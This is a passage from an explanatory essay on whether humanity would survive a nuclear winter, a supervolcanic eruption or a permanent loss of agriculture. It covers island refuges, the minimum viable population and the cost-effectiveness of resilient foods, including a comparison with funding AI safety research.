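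Most of the newer evidence is against a population bottleneck after the Toba eruption. *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) found that people lived there before and after the eruption. According to the University of Queensland's *Stone tools reveal humans survived volcanic super eruption* (2020), genetic studies have found no clear bottleneck at that time, and human teeth from Sumatra, the island where Toba erupted, date from 73,000 to 63,000 years ago. People stayed at Pinnacle Point in South Africa throughout, and EarthSky reports that new tools appeared there shortly afterwards.

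On the other side, *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia*, a 2026 study, reports a gap in human occupation of south-eastern Arabia between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago and suggests that Toba could be a key cause. But the gap may have begun thousands of years before the eruption, and people could have disappeared from one region without humanity coming close to extinction.

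The most detailed climate record from the time of the Toba eruption comes from Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania, where mud settles in a new pair of layers each year. In *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, Park, Lane and colleagues (2026) found a layer of Toba's volcanic glass 0.3 mm thick in this mud. When the air cools, the lake water mixes more deeply and brings up nutrients, so algae bloom and leave a thick pale layer. The year after the eruption has such a layer, but it is no thicker than several from later decades, and the disturbance lasted about 18 months at most. Cooling of more than about 2 °C would have mixed the whole lake and left a different kind of sediment. The eruption's signal was about a quarter of the full range in the record, so they estimate that the cooling peaked at about 0.5 °C and rule out more than 1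 °C.

The near-extinction that worried Oman probably did not happen, but the fact that people survived Toba is only weak evidence that they would survive a severe nuclear winter. If the eruption cooled equatorial Africa by half a degree, people there faced far less cooling than in simulations of a 150 Tg nuclear winter, where tropical land cools by 5 to 12 °C. Northern continents may have cooled more after Toba, because the lake evidence suggests it erupted in the northern winter, when winds would have carried more of its particles north.

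### How few people could repopulate the world

Oman assumed a minimum viable population of 1,000 to 5,000. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts it at around 300 in an interview with Rodriguez. There is a minimum partly because a tiny group can die out through bad luck. If the group has five children in a generation, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them will be the same sex, and one bad winter could kill everyone. The other reason is inbreeding, which makes harmful inherited conditions more common.

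A population below the minimum would not necessarily die out. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* gives the example of the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers grew quickly. This shows that a population can survive a genetic bottleneck, but because the founders lived in towns surrounded by millions of other people, it doesn't show that 350 people could feed and defend themselves alone.

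The survivors would also have to be able to find each other. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Groups of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would draw people together, and some cars would still run for a few years. The calculation leaves out mountains and oceans and assumes that people would want to be found, although fear of disease or violence might keep groups apart.

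### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez considered three catastrophes and asked whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation if civilisation collapsed.

| Killed at first | Survivors at first | Other damage | Number expected to live on | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
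| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure badly damaged, severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | As above, plus biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, perhaps a pandemic, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, the survivors would include hundreds of millions of subsistence farmers. Even if only a tenth of them kept their land and tools, that would leave more than 50 million people who already know how to live without industry.

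The second case resembles a nuclear war followed by a severe nuclear winter. Rodriguez assumes that the war would destroy 55% of stored food and supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance. The remaining supplies would probably last the survivors between one year and a decade or more. People usually cooperate after disasters, but they usually expect help to arrive. Here they would not, so Rodriguez expects them to compete violently for food until the population fell to what the remaining land and stores could support, when they would have less reason to fight.

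In the third case, the stores would last for decades if they didn't spoil, so food would not be the main problem. Rodriguez worries more about droughts, storms and epidemics, which might be more frequent or more severe than expected, and about survivors avoiding each other for too long. As the number of initial survivors fell, the chance of extinction would pass 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even with an undamaged climate and working infrastructure.

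These verdicts are informed guesses. Rodriguez calls the work a first step and reports spending two to three hours on farming in a nuclear winter and about one hour on the natural disasters that might kill 800,000 survivors. The conclusion that most people could die without humanity going extinct is better supported than the exact point at which extinction becomes likely, because people survived for hundreds of thousands of years without modern technology and in very different climates.

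### If all the groups shared the same fate

Rodriguez tests these verdicts with the formula *pⁿ*, the chance that *n* independent groups, each with a risk *p*, all die out. Suppose 99.9% of people died and the remaining 8 million lived in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

The result depends on the number of separate groups. The table shows the same 8 million people divided into groups of different sizes, where each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The last column adds a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group.

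| Groups | People in each | All die out, if independent | All die out, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | Practically zero | 5.0% |
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 80 | 100,000 | 45% | 48% |
| 8 | 1 million | 92% | 93% |

Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too high for the larger groups, since it would mean that almost every group of a million people would end up with fewer than a few hundred survivors. For the 800,000 survivors of the third case, Rodriguez puts the risk of dying out at no more than 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. At those upper limits, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 5,000 if the survivors form 80 groups of 10,000, and 17% if they form 8 groups of 100,000.

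If *c* is the chance of a shared cause, the full formula is

chance of extinction = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

The probability of extinction can never be lower than *c*, the probability of a shared cause that kills every group. If *c* is 5%, extinction is about 150 times as likely for 800 groups as it would be without a shared cause, and splitting people into more groups no longer helps. The 5% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real number. The debate about extinction is therefore mostly about what could reach every group at once.

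Rodriguez mentions several ways the surviving groups could all be harmed together. A nuclear winter would affect all of them to some extent. Survivors everywhere might suffer the same shock and distrust, making cooperation harder. If only one region were habitable, such as part of Australia, a single drought, epidemic or nuclear attack could reach everyone. Rodriguez thinks people would be too widely spread for a single event to do this.

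Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect, even when the groups are separate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each of 800 groups faces a 90% risk of dying out, and a 10% chance that life after a collapse is harder than anyone expects, so that each faces a 99.9% risk. In the harder case, there is a 45% chance that all 800 groups die out, so the overall chance of extinction is about 4.5%. Putting the average risk of 91% into the formula would give practically zero. Justifying a very low estimate of extinction risk therefore requires both many scattered groups and confidence that survival would not be much harder than it seems.

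### The case that humanity might not survive

Steven Starr, a senior scientist at Physicians for Social Responsibility, takes a much darker view in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*. He writes that a war fought with launch-ready American and Russian weapons would put up to 180 million tons of soot into the air, blocking up to 70% of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35% in the Southern. Temperatures in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia would fall below freezing every day for one to three years, and there would be no growing season for many years, probably a decade or longer. Most people and large animals would starve, in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. The few survivors would live among radioactive and chemical pollution from ruined cities.

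Starr calls it debatable whether everyone would die, says there is essentially no way to know without fighting the war, and argues that people should get rid of the weapons without waiting for an answer. Starr's evidence is about most people dying, and it is strongest for the Northern Hemisphere. By Starr's own figure, the Southern Hemisphere would still get about two-thirds of its usual sunlight, which is more light than the wheat in the growth chambers received. Starr also does not discuss fishing, stored food or the places that would cool least.

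### Ladish's argument and the replies to it

Ladish puts the chance of extinction after a full-scale war below 1% and first considers the blasts. If all 14,000 warheads then existing had been as large as one megaton, they would have flattened houses over 2.17 million square kilometres. Ladish compares this with an urban area of 10.2 million square kilometres, but that figure is 2% of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Boyd and Wilson put urban land at about 0.64 million square kilometres. However, the average warhead is probably closer to 100 kilotons. At that size, today's 12,500 warheads would flatten houses over about 0.4 million square kilometres, or about two-thirds of the world's urban land if no blasts overlapped.

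Ladish's margin is therefore much smaller than it looks, but the conclusion holds. Well over a billion people live outside towns and cities, and no nuclear-armed country plans to attack every city on Earth. Africa and South America would probably escape the blasts.

In the same kind of worst case, with every warhead yielding one megaton and exploding at ground level, deadly fallout could cover a larger area of 112 million square kilometres, about three-quarters of the world's land. Real fallout would be much patchier, partly because most warheads aimed at cities would explode in the air, which produces little local fallout. People could also wait in simple shelters of earth and boards until radiation levels dropped.

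Rodriguez scales down an older estimate for a 10,000-megaton war and finds that today's arsenals might make 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land deadly, which could include the homes of a very large number of people. Some of the world's 440 civilian reactors might also melt down if nobody kept their cooling systems running. Australia has only one, and Chernobyl contaminated an area about 2% of Australia's size. Radiation could kill many millions of people, but it is unlikely to reach every group.

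Critics have replied that Ladish's argument covers only deaths within a few decades. A war might leave the survivors unable to rebuild or to deal with a later threat. Refugees might overwhelm New Zealand, and small groups might fail to protect the food they had seized. If survivors had to live by hunting and gathering, many would not know how, and the people who live that way today usually store little food and could starve in a nuclear winter.

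The estimate also applies only to present arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and Ladish agrees that extinction would become more likely if countries built many more warheads or changed their design. A war might also involve engineered diseases. These replies do not show that extinction is likely, but they make 1% a poor guide to the total risk that nuclear war poses to humanity's future.

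In a review, Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expects it to weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Several past mass extinctions probably had more than one cause. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world already under stress from huge lava flows in India. Some researchers think groups of people could survive even an impact of that size. Disease alone is also unlikely to kill everyone. Epidemics brought by European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas, but the survivors have descendants today. A disease that spread through a hungry, scattered population after a war would be a more plausible extinction risk than the war or the disease alone.

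### Island refuges

If one place could keep a few thousand people alive, humanity would not go extinct. Islands in the Southern Hemisphere are the usual candidates. The ocean moderates their climate, and the hemisphere where a catastrophe starts usually loses more sunlight. The Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed states, and *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites an ice-core study in which about 60% of 1,850 eruptions took place in the Northern Hemisphere. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* estimates that New Zealand would cool by no more than 5 °C even in a severe nuclear winter.

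In *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, Boyd and Wilson reduced each island nation's 2013 food production by the crop losses that Xia's team had estimated. They counted an island as able to feed itself if it still produced 2,200 kcal per person per day. Five of the 38 island nations met this threshold at 150 Tg of soot.

| Country | Food produced in 2013 (kcal per person a day) | At 150 Tg | Extra people it could feed |
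|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |

The pair slightly revised these numbers in the published paper, but their conclusions did not change. Together, the five countries could feed roughly 120 million people, including their own populations. That is only about 1.5% of humanity, so the islands could do little to prevent a global famine, but it is 24,000 times the highest estimate of the minimum viable population.

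Producing and distributing food would depend on fuel. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery, only 1.2% of its vehicles are electric, and ships carrying goods between its two main islands need diesel. Its dairy exports alone could provide 142% of its people's calories in a 150 Tg winter, if lorries could still collect the milk and factories could process it. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues say islands could also quickly run out of medicine. Australia produces over three times as much energy as it uses, but it is an American ally with a joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, so an enemy might attack it. Many refugees could also try to reach Australia from South-East Asia. Studies disagree about Iceland, because it is an island but lies so far north that it would cool sharply.

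These weaknesses threaten civilisation much more than human survival. The return to eighteenth-century farming that Boyd and Wilson fear would be a disaster for New Zealand's five million people, many of whom might die. But about 100,000 Māori lived there in the 1760s without outside trade, and that population is well above every estimate of the minimum viable one. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu lack the industry to keep a modern society going without imports, but Jehn, Rössler and colleagues think their people could keep up traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe. If the only aim is to prevent extinction, a place that needs few imports may be safer than a richer one that relies on them.

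### Temporary darkness and permanent loss

Oman thought the outcome might depend heavily on whether the cooling ended after several years or continued. The other reassuring estimates also assume that it would end. In Rodriguez's second and third cases, some land stays usable throughout, and stored food and fishing have to make up the shortfall for a decade at most. Then people can return to preindustrial farming.

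A permanent total loss of agriculture would remove this fallback. Even a small group with a huge store of grain could not live on it forever, because well-kept grain eventually spoils. The loss would also reach every field on Earth, making it a shared cause in the formula. Scattering survivors across many countries would therefore give much less protection.

If only land crops failed, people could still fish. The present wild sea catch has enough calories for about 40 million people. Modern fleets need fuel and spare parts, but even a thousandth of the catch would feed about 40,000. Extinction would still be unlikely if the sea stayed healthy and enough people knew how to get food from it. In the strictest version of Richards's thought experiment, people cannot get food from the sea either, and they cannot use or replace the dead wood needed for low-technology foods such as mushrooms. Once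 reserves ran out, manufactured food might be the only way to survive.

Manufacturing food takes far more people than repopulation does. One of Richards's protein factories could feed about 470,000 people, but only with a steady supply of gas, power and parts. A few thousand survivors could have enough genetic variety to repopulate and still be unable to run such a factory or keep it supplied. Estimates of the minimum viable population do not cover this case, because they assume that people can get food from the land or sea. Keeping a food industry running could take millions of people.

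Richards's guesses about which countries could replace farming before their food ran out give a rough idea of the danger. The United States and Canada each have a 45% chance, and the seven other countries in the earlier table have between 5% and 20%. If the nine outcomes were independent, the chance that all of them would fail is

0.55² × 0.8³ × 0.85 × 0.9² × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

If the same problems stopped every country, it could be as high as 55%. Smaller groups might survive a national failure, so neither number is an estimate of extinction risk. But both are far above anything Oman, Ladish or Rodriguez suggests for a nuclear winter.

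A permanent loss on this scale is much less likely than a nuclear winter, because natural plant diseases rarely attack more than a few related crops. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review mentions two causes that could do more damage. One is a deliberate attack with diseases that destroy food sources. The other is mirror bacteria, artificial cells whose molecules would be the mirror images of those in all known life. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for an end to work towards making them, because the bacteria might escape their natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If such bacteria spread through soil and infected many kinds of plants, farming might not return. They might also infect people, so survivors would need protection from disease as well as a new source of food.

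### Surviving but never recovering

Most of the evidence above is about people dying out within decades. Much less of it is about failure to recover, which Rodriguez treats as a separate outcome in the 80,000 Hours interview. The farming, fishing and scattered settlements that make extinction unlikely could also support a population that stays small and poor indefinitely.

Survivors would have several advantages over the people who first built an industrial civilisation. They would have domesticated crops, scrap metal, millions of books and the knowledge that things like electricity and vaccines are possible. Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* describes how a group could go from purifying water and basic farming to making fertiliser and simple versions of modern technology. Rodriguez also points out that many societies have collapsed without recovering, but humanity has carried on because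 other societies were unaffected.

Recovery could still fail. Miners have already taken much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach, so a second industrial revolution might need different fuels. The remaining engineers could die before training anyone. After a global collapse, no unaffected society could bring back lost skills, which is why Boyd and Wilson want at least one island to keep its industry. The survivors could also face another war or a new disease before rebuilding.

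Natural hazards would probably take a long time to drive a population that never recovered to extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a study that estimated, from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that the yearly chance of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000. At that limit, people who stayed at a pre-industrial level would have about a 1% chance of dying out over 10,000 years and about 11% over 100,000 years. They would also have lost the ability to deflect asteroids. The greater loss would be the long future that civilisation might otherwise have had, which is the loss Parfit had in mind.

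When Rodriguez looked for research on whether civilisation would recover, experts offered many hypotheses, but none could name a paper or even an unpublished document on the question.

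## How much risk preparation would remove, and at what cost

With so little research on recovery, any estimate of how much preparation would protect humanity has to include a guess about it. Breaking the risk into three parts shows how much depends on that guess:

risk = chance of the catastrophe × chance that civilisation then collapses × chance that humanity then dies out or never recovers

Resilient foods mainly lower the chance of collapse, by keeping people fed during the crisis. They would also help a little after a collapse, because people who knew how to farm seaweed or grow wheat in the tropics would be more likely to survive. They would not prevent a war or an eruption. The risk of extinction is the chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that it causes a collapse, multiplied by the chance that the collapse leads to extinction. Halving any one of these halves the whole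 risk, so the best use of money depends on which is cheapest to halve.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose that full-scale nuclear war has the 1% yearly chance given earlier, or about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and that every such war causes a 150 Tg nuclear winter.

Oman's estimate of extinction after such a winter, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, already includes both the chance of collapse and the chance that everyone then dies. Multiplying it by 0.63 gives a risk of about 6 to 60 in a million over the century. Perfect preparation could remove at most that much extinction risk by this route. If resilient foods removed 30% of it, the risk would fall by about 2 to 20 in a million.

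For people alive now, famine after the same war would be a far greater danger than extinction. An extinction risk of 6 in a million to 6 in 100,000 corresponds to about 50,000 to 500,000 expected deaths among today's population. Xia's team estimated that 5.3 billion people would be without food after a 150 Tg war, and 63% of that is 3.3 billion.

A 1% yearly chance may be too high. Denkenberger's organisation, ALLFED, puts the chance of a total loss of food production this century at about 10%, or roughly 0.1% a year. *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter*, a study by CEARCH, which compares causes for donors, also gives about 0.1% a year, for a war with at least 100 nuclear detonations in the United States, Russia or China. At that rate the chance over a century is 9.5%, and the most extinction risk that preparation could remove falls to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

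The authors of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* show one way to arrive at a yearly figure. They began with a study of how the United States or Russia might launch its missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. They expressed its result as a fraction with an average of 2%, and added one to the bottom for each year without such a war. After 47 years, from 1975 to 2022, the average had fallen to about 0.8%:

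0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19) ≈ 2.0%

0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 30.19 + 47) ≈ 0.8%

This covers only a war started by mistake between two countries, so it leaves out deliberate attacks and any war involving China.

### If recovery is in doubt

The answer changes far more when the estimate includes permanent damage short of extinction. The 2022 study estimated the share of humanity's long-term potential that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy, counting extinction, collapse without recovery, and subtler harms such as worse values that make later catastrophes more likely. Sandberg, a co-author, put the loss at 7% on average, and researchers in a survey put it at 42%. The study also quotes a 30% estimate from 80,000 Hours. The table applies the same 63% chance of war to each figure.

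| Estimate | What it counts | Loss if the war happens | Most that preparation could remove over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Extinction | 0.001–0.01% | 0.0006–0.006% |
| Ladish (upper limit) | Extinction | 1% | 0.6% |
| Sandberg | All lasting damage | 7% | 4% |
| 80,000 Hours | All lasting damage | 30% | 19% |
| Survey of researchers | All lasting damage | 42% | 27% |

The highest estimate is at least 4,000 times Oman's. Even if extinction is as unlikely as Oman thinks, a small chance that a collapse would be permanent adds a lot to the risk. If a nuclear winter had a 20% chance of causing collapse, and a collapse had a 10% chance of being permanent, the risk over the century would be 1.3%, which is 200 times the top of the range based on Oman's estimate.

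Estimates of the risk of extinction alone also vary enormously. In the discussion of CEARCH's study, Vasco Grilo put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion. Grilo compared this with a forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The typical expert there put the risk at about 4 in 100,000 a year, more than seven million times higher.

A permanent loss of plants is a separate risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of one this century is 1 in 10,000. Richards's guesses about nine countries imply a 10 to 55% chance that all nine would fail to replace farming in time. If extinction followed whenever they all failed, the added risk would be 10 to 55 in a million, about the same as Oman's estimate of the total extinction risk from nuclear winter. This is an upper figure, because some groups might survive by fishing. Among resilient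 foods, only those made in factories could do much to reduce this risk.

### The price of a life saved

Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally*, considered a smaller disaster, a sudden 10% loss of the world's food, and put its chance at 0.3 to 3% a year. An eruption like Tambora's contributes about 0.1%, an accidental nuclear war about 0.2%, and extreme weather about 1%. They assumed that without resilient foods such a loss would kill 20 million to 2 billion people, with a middle value of 400 million.

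They then estimated how much four kinds of preparation would raise the chance that resilient foods prevented the famine. Each row in the table adds to the one above it.

| Preparation | Chance of success | Cost of this step | Years it stays useful | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What existed in 2016 | 0.1–1% | – | – | – |
| International plan | 1–10% | $1–30 million | 3–30 | $0.30–300 |
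| Research | 3–30% | $10–100 million | 6–60 | $0.30–400 |
| Development outside the laboratory | 7–70% | $10–100 million | 6–60 | $0.20–400 |
| Training | 9–90% | $10–100 billion | 10 | $200–700,000 |

The calculation for the plan, using middle values, is

0.95% a year × 400 million deaths × 2.8 points more chance of success × 9.5 years ≈ 1 million lives

The plan would cost about $5.5 million, or roughly $5 per life saved. At the time, the most effective charities for the world's poorest people saved a life for about $3,000.

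The cost estimates have some basis. For example, the research budget would pay for about 30 to 300 targeted experiments. But the chances of success are guesses with wide margins, because there was no evidence to draw on. If the plan raised the chance of success by a hundredth as much as estimated, it would cost about $540 per life, still well below $3,000. If, in addition, the disaster would have killed only 20 million people, the cost would rise to about $10,800 per life, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

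Denkenberger and Pearce (2017), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, assumed a 0.3% yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would cause mass starvation in the United States. Together, these give a yearly chance of mass starvation from nuclear war of about 1 in 1,700. They found that planning, research and development would cost at most $20,000 per American life saved, while the country typically pays millions of dollars to save a life.

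CEARCH used a different method and reached a less favourable but still strong result. It estimates that a campaign costing about $1 million to persuade governments to prepare would prevent 6,000 deaths on average, or one for every $170. Counting illness and economic losses as well, it rates the campaign as about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Policy experts guessed that two people working for five years would have a 25% chance of achieving a significant change in one country. The least certain part of the estimate is how much such a change would improve the response to a disaster.

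CEARCH expects most of the harm to come from cooling of 1 to 4 °C over land, which large eruptions cause more often than wars do. In such a disaster, governments could prevent most of the famine by keeping trade open, redirecting feed and distributing food well. CEARCH therefore recommends putting extra money into persuading governments before funding pilot factories. ALLFED replied that CEARCH had underestimated the chance of nuclear war, the number of warheads and the amount of soot. It added that good policy advice requires research, and that resilient foods could help in smaller disasters because a 1% loss of food raises prices by about 7%.

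The dispute about soot affects these estimates most. CEARCH's 75th-percentile estimate of cooling rose from 0.66 to 1.24 °C when it considered only wars with more than 1,000 detonations, and to 3 °C when it instead used soot levels closer to those of Toon's group. Settling how cities burn would therefore improve these estimates more than better forecasts of escalation would.

### The 2022 comparison with AI safety

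In their 2022 study, Denkenberger, Sandberg and their colleagues examined whether donors concerned with humanity's long-term future should fund resilient foods or research on making advanced AI safe, which many of those donors considered the top priority. They built two versions of the model, one using the survey and the other using Sandberg's own judgement. The table gives average inputs, and the gains are the product of the three rows above them.

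| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's potential lost | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss removed by preparation | 30% | 20% |
| **Gain from each year of being prepared for war** | **0.08%** | **0.007%** |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food loss | 3% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's potential lost | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss removed by preparation | 30% | 30% |
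| **Gain from each year of being prepared for a 10% loss** | **0.12%** | **0.0001%** |
| Cost of preparing | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparation lasts | 20 | 75 |

In the survey version, more than half of the benefit comes from preparing for the 10% food loss, because the researchers thought such a loss would reduce humanity's potential by 13%. Sandberg's figure for the same loss is about 400 times smaller. Sandberg's figure looks more plausible, because Tambora caused hunger on several continents, but it is hard to see how it reduced humanity's potential by anything close to 13%.

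The estimate for AI assumes that about 500 researchers would be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrived, and that each additional researcher would cost $6 million over a career. Doubling all their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes.

The comparison of resilient foods with AI safety assumes that the value of an extra dollar halves each time total spending doubles. The world had spent less than $1 million directly on resilient foods, so the next dollar would do about 100 times as much good as the hundred-millionth. The estimated chance that the next dollar would do more good on resilient foods than on AI safety was 98–99%. For the last dollar of the budget ($100 million in the survey version), it was 84–93%. The result for the next dollar reversed only when three inputs were set to pessimistic values in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's.

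These percentages follow from the model's inputs, and according to the study, uncertainty outside the model is larger than uncertainty within it. Only 8 of the 32 researchers contacted answered the survey. Two of the eight had co-written the study, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. The questions also presupposed that war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help. The respondents estimated that ALLFED had already reduced the long-term damage from a nuclear war by 4%, for under $1 million, while Sandberg estimated 0.4%.

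The share of damage that preparation would remove is a guess in both versions, and it depends on enough industry surviving to build the food factories. One study in ALLFED's review of its work in 2025 estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could cut world industrial output by 25%.

The AI side of the comparison is now out of date. The study cites GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a sign that AI was becoming more general, and it puts spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. In ALLFED's 2025 emergency appeal, Denkenberger said that AI safety should get more money in total, but that extra money for resilience was still competitive because the field had so little. A companion study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, reached the same conclusion about total spending. It found with only 50–88% confidence that spending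 about $40 million on preparing for infrastructure loss would do more good than spending it on AI safety.

### Other uses of the same money

At $200 a tonne, $100 million would buy 500,000 tonnes of grain, enough to feed the world for about two and a half hours. An extra month of food for everyone would cost about $30 billion, or 300 times as much. On these figures, $100 million of research is the better choice if it has more than a 1 in 300 chance of producing as much food as that extra month of reserves. Grain is more certain to work, though, and governments could recover much of the cost by selling it later.

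The comparison reverses when the aim is to prevent extinction. The same 500,000 tonnes could feed about 230,000 people for ten years, far more than the minimum viable population. Stocks of grain, seed and tools on several remote islands could therefore reduce extinction risk more per dollar than factories designed to feed billions. Refuges that kept a modern economy going would cost much more, though some parts, such as growing fuel for New Zealand's tractors, would take little land.

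Preventing a nuclear war would be better than surviving one, since it would also save the 360 million people that Xia's team expected the largest war to kill directly. But governments already spend heavily on prevention. One American agency alone was due to receive $2 billion for non-proliferation in 2021, according to *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. An extra $100 million spread over 20 years would add 0.25% to that budget. This addition would have to cut the chance of war by 30% to match what the survey respondents expected of resilient foods. Money may not be what limits prevention, however. Ladish's proposal that the nuclear powers promise not to target most cities would cost almost nothing if their leaders agreed to it.

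Guarding crops against disease would reduce the risk of losing all plants for good, the catastrophe that resilient foods handle worst. Governments could watch for new diseases, keep a wide range of seed varieties and restrict the most dangerous research. If these measures halved the illustrative 1 in 10,000 chance of this loss, extinction risk would fall by 5 to 28 in a million. They would also recover part of their cost in ordinary years, because farmers lose crops to disease every season.

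### Could a backup food supply make war more likely?

Leaders who feared famine less might keep more nuclear weapons or be readier to use them. CEARCH also warns that rival nuclear powers might see famine planning as preparation for an attack. It thinks neither problem is likely if governments prepare for food shocks in general, including those caused by volcanic eruptions and crop failures.

The 2022 study estimated how much of a backup plan's benefit would be lost if a lower expected death toll led countries to keep larger arsenals. When scientists first warned of nuclear winter, the expected death toll of a war rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% while the Cold War lasted, which the study estimates reduced the potential damage by about 10%. Dividing that 10% fall in damage by the 1,000% rise in the expected toll gives 0.01, or a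 loss of about 1% of the plan's benefit. To allow for error, the survey version uses 4%, and Sandberg's uses 0.4%. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single episode with many other causes and measures the number of weapons, not the willingness to use them.

A break-even calculation avoids some of this difficulty. If resilient foods remove a share *m* of the harm from a war, they do more good than harm unless they raise the chance of war by more than

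*m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

If preparation removes 30% of the extinction risk from a war, war would have to become 43% more likely to cancel the benefit. The figure is 25% if preparation removes 20% of the risk, and about 5% if it removes 5%. The objection that preparation could make war more likely is therefore strongest if the foods work badly while leaders believe that they work well.

In the forum post *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods*, Denkenberger argues that a food plan would leave deterrence intact, since the ability to kill half of an enemy's population is deterrent enough. Missile shields would be more dangerous because they could make a first strike look attractive, whereas a food plan would leave the attacker's cities open to retaliation.

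### What governments and funders had done by 2026

By 2026, most of the work was proposals from researchers. ALLFED set up a policy team in 2024 and published a plan that year for feeding Argentina after a loss of sunlight. It has also written reports on what national response plans for the United States and Australia should contain. Boyd and Wilson have published detailed studies of New Zealand, which ALLFED has listed as a possible next country for a plan. ALLFED expects governments to copy each other, so it looks for countries where officials are most likely to act first.

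For a loss of sunlight, it recommends research on moving crops and plans for switching them quickly. For a loss of infrastructure, it recommends that governments decide in advance how to ration fuel and electricity, and that they protect food systems from cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses. It also recommends stockpiling protective equipment so that food and power workers could keep working through a severe pandemic.

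Funding for this work has fallen. ALLFED appealed for $800,000 in 2025 as funders turned towards AI safety. Its main funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, cut its support, which forced ALLFED to halve its budget, and it reduced its staff that June. According to ALLFED's review of the year, it still began a project on American policy with money from Longview Philanthropy, made contact with Japanese policymakers through the University of Tokyo, and worked with the UN's disaster risk office.

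In *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* (September 2026), Jehn was still asking governments to take three basic steps: include nuclear war, huge eruptions and continent-wide blackouts in their national risk assessments, agree on emergency trade rules, and pay for pilot projects.

The pilots need not be expensive. In a funding request, ALLFED estimated that a basic national plan would cost $10,000, or about $100,000 with more consultation, and gave prices for four trials aimed at known bottlenecks:

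| Pilot | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greenhouse that people could build quickly | $160,000 | 1 year |
| Machine for twisting seaweed rope | $170,000 | 2 years |
| Machine for making greenhouse film | $250,000 | 2 years |
| Converting a university's small paper plant to make sugar | $2.2 million | 4 years |

All four would cost about $2.8 million, less than 0.4% of the price of one of Richards's protein factories.
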